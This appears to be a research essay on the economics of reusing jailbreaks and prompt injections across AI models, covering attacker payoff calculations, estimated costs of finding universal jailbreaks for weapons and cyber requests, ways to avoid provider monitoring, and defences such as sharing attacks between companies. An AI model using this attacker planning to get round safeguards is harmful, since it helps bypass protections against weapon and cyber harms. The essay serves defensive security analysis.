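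An attacker gains nothing from success on a privately run source model alone. Someone who has a model's parameters can remove its refusals directly, so a jailbreak gives them no help they couldn't already get. Hijacking an agent on their own computer gives them access only to what they already control. (Another company's product built on the same model is a separate target with its own value.) The whole payoff from developing prompts offline therefore has to come from transfer.

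The transfer multiplier measures how much reuse adds. If the attacker would otherwise have used the attack only on target *k*, then

transfer multiplier = Σ*t*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / *t*ₖ*v*ₖ

### Two attacks on six targets

Suppose an attacker faces four weak targets, where a success is worth 1, and two robust targets, where it is worth 10. The attacker has two attacks, one developed against a privately run weak open-weight model and the other against robust target A. The values are invented, but the success rates loosely follow those in Gray Swan's Arena for attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL and Claude Opus 4.5.

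| Target | Value of a success | Attack from the weak open model | Attack from robust target A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of four weak targets | 1 | 40% | 70% |
| Robust target A | 10 | 0.5% | 50% |
| Robust target B | 10 | 0.5% | 44% |

The first attack has an expected value of 4 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.005 × 10 = 1.7. The second has an expected value of 4 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.44 × 10 = 12.2, about seven times as much.

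The second attack has the higher total payoff, 12.2 compared with 1.7, but the lower multiplier. If the attacker would otherwise have used it only on target A, its multiplier is 12.2/5, or about 2.4. The first attack's multiplier is 1.7/0.4, or about 4.3, if the attacker would otherwise have used it on a single weak target, and 34 if that single target was robust. A large multiplier can just mean that the attack was worth very little on the original target.

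Excluding trial costs, the first attack breaks even at a development cost of 1.7 and the second at 12.2. Without transfer, the second would break even at 5, so transfer changes whether it is worth developing only when its development cost is between 5 and 12.2.

The attacker should prefer the second attack as long as it costs at most 10.5 more than the first. If the first costs 0.2, the second can cost up to 10.7, more than fifty times as much. Trial costs hardly change the gap. At 0.1 per target, the first attack is no longer worth trying on the robust targets, because its expected value there is 0.05 each. Its total falls to 1.2 and the second attack's falls to 11.6, a gap of 10.4.

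Attackers can work cheaply and unseen on open-weight models, but the attacks that transferred most widely in the Arena were those on a closed model that only its provider can run privately. Participants succeeded against Opus about once in 200 attempts, and outside a competition the provider could see all of those attempts. Carlini and colleagues suggest that companies monitor their traffic for new attacks, but note that attackers can avoid this by using open models.

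Leaving aside development costs, the first attack becomes the better choice only if, more than 86% of the time, the provider catches the second attack during development and gets it blocked everywhere. Robust closed models may therefore be attractive places to develop attacks even if the provider is fairly vigilant.

### When one success is enough

Adding up the payoff across targets makes sense for prompt injection, where each target has its own victims, but less sense for jailbreaks. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one good answer, so a second model that gives the same answer adds almost nothing.

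Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks accounts for this by measuring what a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had got a model to find the flaw before anyone else could. Today the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects the flaw.

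Suppose all six models in the example could give an equally useful answer, and success on each model is independent. The attack from the weak source then gets at least one answer 87% of the time, and the attack from the robust source 99.8% of the time, so the sevenfold advantage almost disappears. But if only the two robust models are capable enough to give a useful answer, the attack from the weak source gets one 1% of the time and the attack from the robust source 72% of the time.

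The chance that the second attack works on at least one robust model depends on whether its successes on the two are independent. If it works on one 50% of the time and on the other 44% of the time, that chance could be anywhere from 50% to 94%. The earlier totals didn't depend on the independence assumption, because expected values add however the successes are related.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of its tests, argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so overall security depends heavily on the weakest model within reach. That holds for any task the weakest model can do well, and an attacker with such a task hardly needs prompts that transfer to the robust models. Transfer to the robust models matters most when they can do something the weaker ones can't.

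### What it costs to break a model directly

Instead of transferring an attack from another model, an attacker can develop one on the target itself. Timm and colleagues used two methods to estimate the cost of doing this for universal jailbreaks.

The headline costs, $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, are the money spent on randomly assembled attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For cyberattacks alone, Grok's average was $24.

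The second method estimates the expected cost to an attacker who wants just one universal jailbreak in one area. This attacker picks candidates in random order and tries each on eight requests. If a candidate works on at least half, the attacker tests it further, up to 103 requests in total, and stops at the first candidate that works on at least 75%. (The researchers chose 103 so that the test would wrongly accept a jailbreak with a true rate of 75% at most 5% of the time, and would accept one with a true rate of 85% about 80% of the time.) The estimate is

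cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy factor

If a share *s* of candidates passes the first screen, each candidate takes an average of 8 + 95*s* attempts. Say an attempt costs 5 cents and 10% of candidates pass. Each candidate then takes 17.5 attempts on average, which cost about 88 cents. If one candidate in 100 is universal, finding one costs about $88 on average, before applying the redundancy factor.

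That factor raises the cost when the working jailbreaks resemble one another. The overlap between two jailbreaks is the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either, leaving out techniques common to every candidate. For *n* equally good jailbreaks with an average overlap of ρ, the factor is 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. Ten jailbreaks with nothing in common give a factor of 1. If their average overlap is 0.2, the factor is 2.8 and the cost rises from $88 to about $245.

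This correction may not belong in the attacker's costs. Someone who picks at random from 1,000 candidates, ten of which work, should need the same number of picks on average whether or not the ten are alike. Overlap among the ten matters more after a fix, because a company that blocks one shared technique may block them all. The estimates for Grok and Gemini may therefore be too high.

These are the estimates from the second method:

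| Area | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | More than $14,200 |
| Biological | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | More than $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | More than $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | More than $14,200 |

By the simple average, cyberattacks are the cheapest area in which to break Grok, but by the second method they are the most expensive of the four areas where it broke. Individual dollar figures are therefore rough, although the models' order stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions. The screen makes a large difference to the cost. Without it, breaking Grok would cost between $719 and $954 in the same four areas.

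Where the researchers found no universal jailbreak, the formula would give an infinite cost. They instead assumed an expected number of about three in the pool, the largest that would still produce none at least 5% of the time. This gives a lower bound, and the true cost could be far higher.

This lower bound applies only to this kind of search. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the target's answers, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts may also be cheaper than random search. The UK institute's team that Davies described took over seven hours to break one well-defended model in 2025. At a hypothetical rate of $500 an hour, seven hours would cost $3,500, about a quarter of the lower bound for the newer models.

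The figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and building something similar would add to the development cost. According to the announcement, the figures measure how hard an attack is to find and aren't market prices.

### How much transfer can save

Suppose an attacker could break target *i* directly at a cost of *D*ᵢ. Before doing so, they try an attack they already have. If it works, they save *D*ᵢ, and if it fails, they can still develop a new one. When the target isn't worth the direct cost, the attacker gains *v*ᵢ from a successful transfer instead. The expected benefit of trying is therefore

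*t*ᵢ × (the smaller of *D*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ) − *q*ᵢ

So transfer can never save an attacker more than the cost of breaking the target directly. The table combines the Leaderboard's costs with invented transfer rates. It assumes that a universal jailbreak is worth more to the attacker than it costs to find, and it leaves out trial costs.

| Target | Direct cost | Transfer rate | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
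| Grok 4.5 | $58 | 40% | $23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | 40% | $111 |
| Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol | At least $14,200 | 0.5% | At least $71 |
| Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol | At least $14,200 | 44% | At least $6,200 |

Even excellent transfer to Grok saves an attacker at most tens of dollars, so one who has the toolkit might as well develop a new attack from scratch. A 0.5% chance of transfer to the robust models is worth three times as much as a 40% chance of transfer to Grok, if trying the attack costs less than $71.

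A rate of 0.5% may be too high. None of the 385 expert-chosen attacks that were universal on Grok was universal on Claude or GPT. If the attacks were independent, that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 0.8%. Transfer could save attackers the most against the targets where the evidence for it is weakest.

Falling development costs would reduce the savings further. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to make tailored attacks cheap enough to build for each victim. If an attacker can produce a new attack on each target for a few dollars, the attacker has little reason to reuse an old one that may no longer work.

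### Trying many candidates

A low transfer rate matters less to an attacker with hundreds of attacks. If each has an independent 1% chance of working on a robust target, the chance that at least one of 100 works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A 1% rate is realistic for some current models, since Gray Swan measured 1.4% for chemical-weapons requests to GPT-6.2 Astra.

But 100 attacks developed on one source model are unlikely to fail independently. If they consist of ten groups of ten near-copies, and each group succeeds or fails together, the chance of at least one success drops to about 10%. If all 100 rely on the same trick, the chance is 1%, the same as for a single attack. An attacker can improve the odds by using several source models and different kinds of attack, which takes more work.

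Trying many candidates also gives up much of the secrecy of offline development. Suppose the provider closes the attacker's account after 5% of failed attempts. If each attempt works with probability *t* and each failure leads to closure with probability *d*, the chance of success before closure is

*t* / (*t* + (1 − *t*)*d*)

For *t* = 1% and *d* = 5%, the chance of success before closure is about 17%, so the attacker would need about six accounts on average. An attack with a 44% chance of working per attempt would succeed before closure 94% of the time. Detection therefore hurts an attacker with many weak candidates far more than an attacker with a single good candidate. The comparison again assumes independent attempts, and correlated failures would make the many-candidates approach worse.

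Private testing can still help an attacker decide what to send first. In the web-agent experiment by Korgul and colleagues, an injection that worked on DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely as an average one to work on GPT-5. Doubling the success rate roughly halves the number of attempts an attacker needs, and perhaps the chance of being noticed. Testing would not reduce the number of attempts if results on the source model didn't predict success on the target.

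### A better source model

Attackers would face less of a dilemma if they could download a robust model that shared weaknesses with the closed ones. Suppose an attack developed on such a model worked 70% of the time on the weak targets and 44% of the time on both robust ones. Its expected value would be 2.8 + 8.8 = 11.6, almost as much as the attack from robust target A, and the attacker could develop it in private.

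Some open-weight models now do well on security tests. In August 2026, the *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (F5, 2026) gave Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron-3 Ultra a score of 94.65, close to Claude Opus 5's 94.68 and below Claude Fable 5's 98.01. But F5, which sells security products, also reports that open models are catching up in capability while the security gap stays the same.

Models with similar scores may have different weaknesses. A robust source model also makes development harder, since fewer of the attacker's attempts will work even in private, but those failures use only computing time. If attacks that beat a robust open model transferred as widely as those that beat Opus, the attacker could accept a very large number of private failures.

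Better open models can also help attackers by writing the attacks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacking model. The paper concludes that increasingly capable open models raise the risk to existing systems. This isn't evidence about transfer, because a model that writes good attacks can also work directly on the target. Better attacking models may make transfer less important by making new attacks easier to produce.

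### Many small products with one ancestor

Products that companies build from the same open-weight model offer attackers a more modest opportunity. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, between a third and a little over half of the suffixes that worked on the original model also worked on a fine-tuned version. An attacker may gain little from each product, but there could be many such products.

Suppose 50 products share an ancestor model, an attack developed on that model works on 40% of them, and each success is worth 0.2 to the attacker. The attack's expected value is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 per product and 50 × 0.08 = 4 across all 50, more than twice that of the attack from the weak open model in the earlier example.

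Trial costs now matter much more. If identifying each product's ancestor and delivering the attack costs 0.05, the trials cost 2.5 in total and only 1.5 remains. At 0.08 per product, nothing remains. Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers have mostly ignored software with few users because each program needs its own exploit. A shared ancestor removes some of that work, and language models could do more of the rest, such as finding the products and adapting the delivery.

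The rewards would also be modest. A small company's customer-service bot might expose some personal data, but it probably won't give more help with weapons than the open model the attacker already has. Shared ancestry between the two models is therefore more useful for prompt injection than for jailbreaks.

### How long the attack lasts

So far we have assumed that each success has a fixed value. But the value of many attacks, such as an injection that steals data from each new user, depends on how long they keep working.

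Suppose an attack works on six products and earns the same amount per day from each until the company blocks it. Each company has a 5% chance per day of noticing. If the companies act separately, the attack lasts 20 days on average on each product, or 120 product-days in total, which is a multiplier of 6 over a single product.

Now suppose the first company to notice warns the others, and they all block the attack immediately. The chance that at least one of the six notices on a given day is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%, so the attack lasts about 3.8 days on average. That gives 23 product-days, barely more than the 20 from attacking a single product. The multiplier falls to about 1.1 because each added product increases the daily payoff but also adds a company that might notice the attack.

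Real fixes would be slower and less complete than this, so the attacker would keep some of the advantage. An attacker could also go after the most valuable targets first. Fast fixes do little about jailbreaks that are useful immediately, because someone who needs a single set of instructions may be finished within an hour. Companies can stop that person only by blocking the attack before its first use.

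### Defences that carry across models

Developers can reuse defences across models, just as attackers reuse prompts. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Llama model to look for signs of manipulation in a conversation before answering. Across seven kinds of multi-turn jailbreak, the average attack success rate fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. The same training method reduced the rate from 77.0% to 13.8% on Qwen3-8B, a model from a different company. The Llama model remained about as willing as before to answer harmless questions on sensitive topics.

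The training set included conversations from five of the seven kinds of attack. The other two succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time against the defended Llama model, so the defence seems to cover more than the attacks it was trained on. Each model still needed its own training run, so companies would share the data and method instead of installing one finished fix.

Miah and colleagues also calculated the effort per successful jailbreak by dividing the average effort per harmful request by the success rate. It was 3.1 to 122 times higher than for the undefended model, depending on the attack. The highest figure is uncertain because it rests on only two successes in 120 requests (1.7%). Even a threefold increase in cost would matter for an attack close to breaking even, though it would leave a $58 jailbreak very affordable.

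Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the confidentiality agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks don't clearly allow a researcher to tell a second affected company. As a result, the jailbreaks that most need sharing may reach only the first company to receive them. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 explicitly lets researchers report the same finding elsewhere.

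The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the arrangement, and they propose an independent clearing house that would notify every affected company at once. In the six-product example, notifying every company at once would reduce the multiplier from 6 to 1.1.

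Companies already pool some of their testing. The first Arena offered $40,000 in prizes and collected 8,648 successful attacks, for less than $5 in prize money each. But Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full set to the British and American government institutes. Anthropic's competitors therefore didn't automatically get the attacks that had broken Opus, even though these were the most likely to work on their own models. They could, however, ask Gray Swan to test a model against the benchmark sample.

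Severity ratings could encourage companies to deal with transferable attacks first. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10, with 25% of the score based on the share of tested vendors affected and 15% on the share of tested models affected. A jailbreak that works on one of five vendors and two of ten models gets 0.8 points for breadth, while one that works on all of them gets 4. The rest depends on how well the jailbreak adapts to different subjects and how dangerous the answers are.

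The industry hasn't settled on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed one in November 2026. The proposed scale grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, and is modelled on the system that security teams use to rate software flaws.
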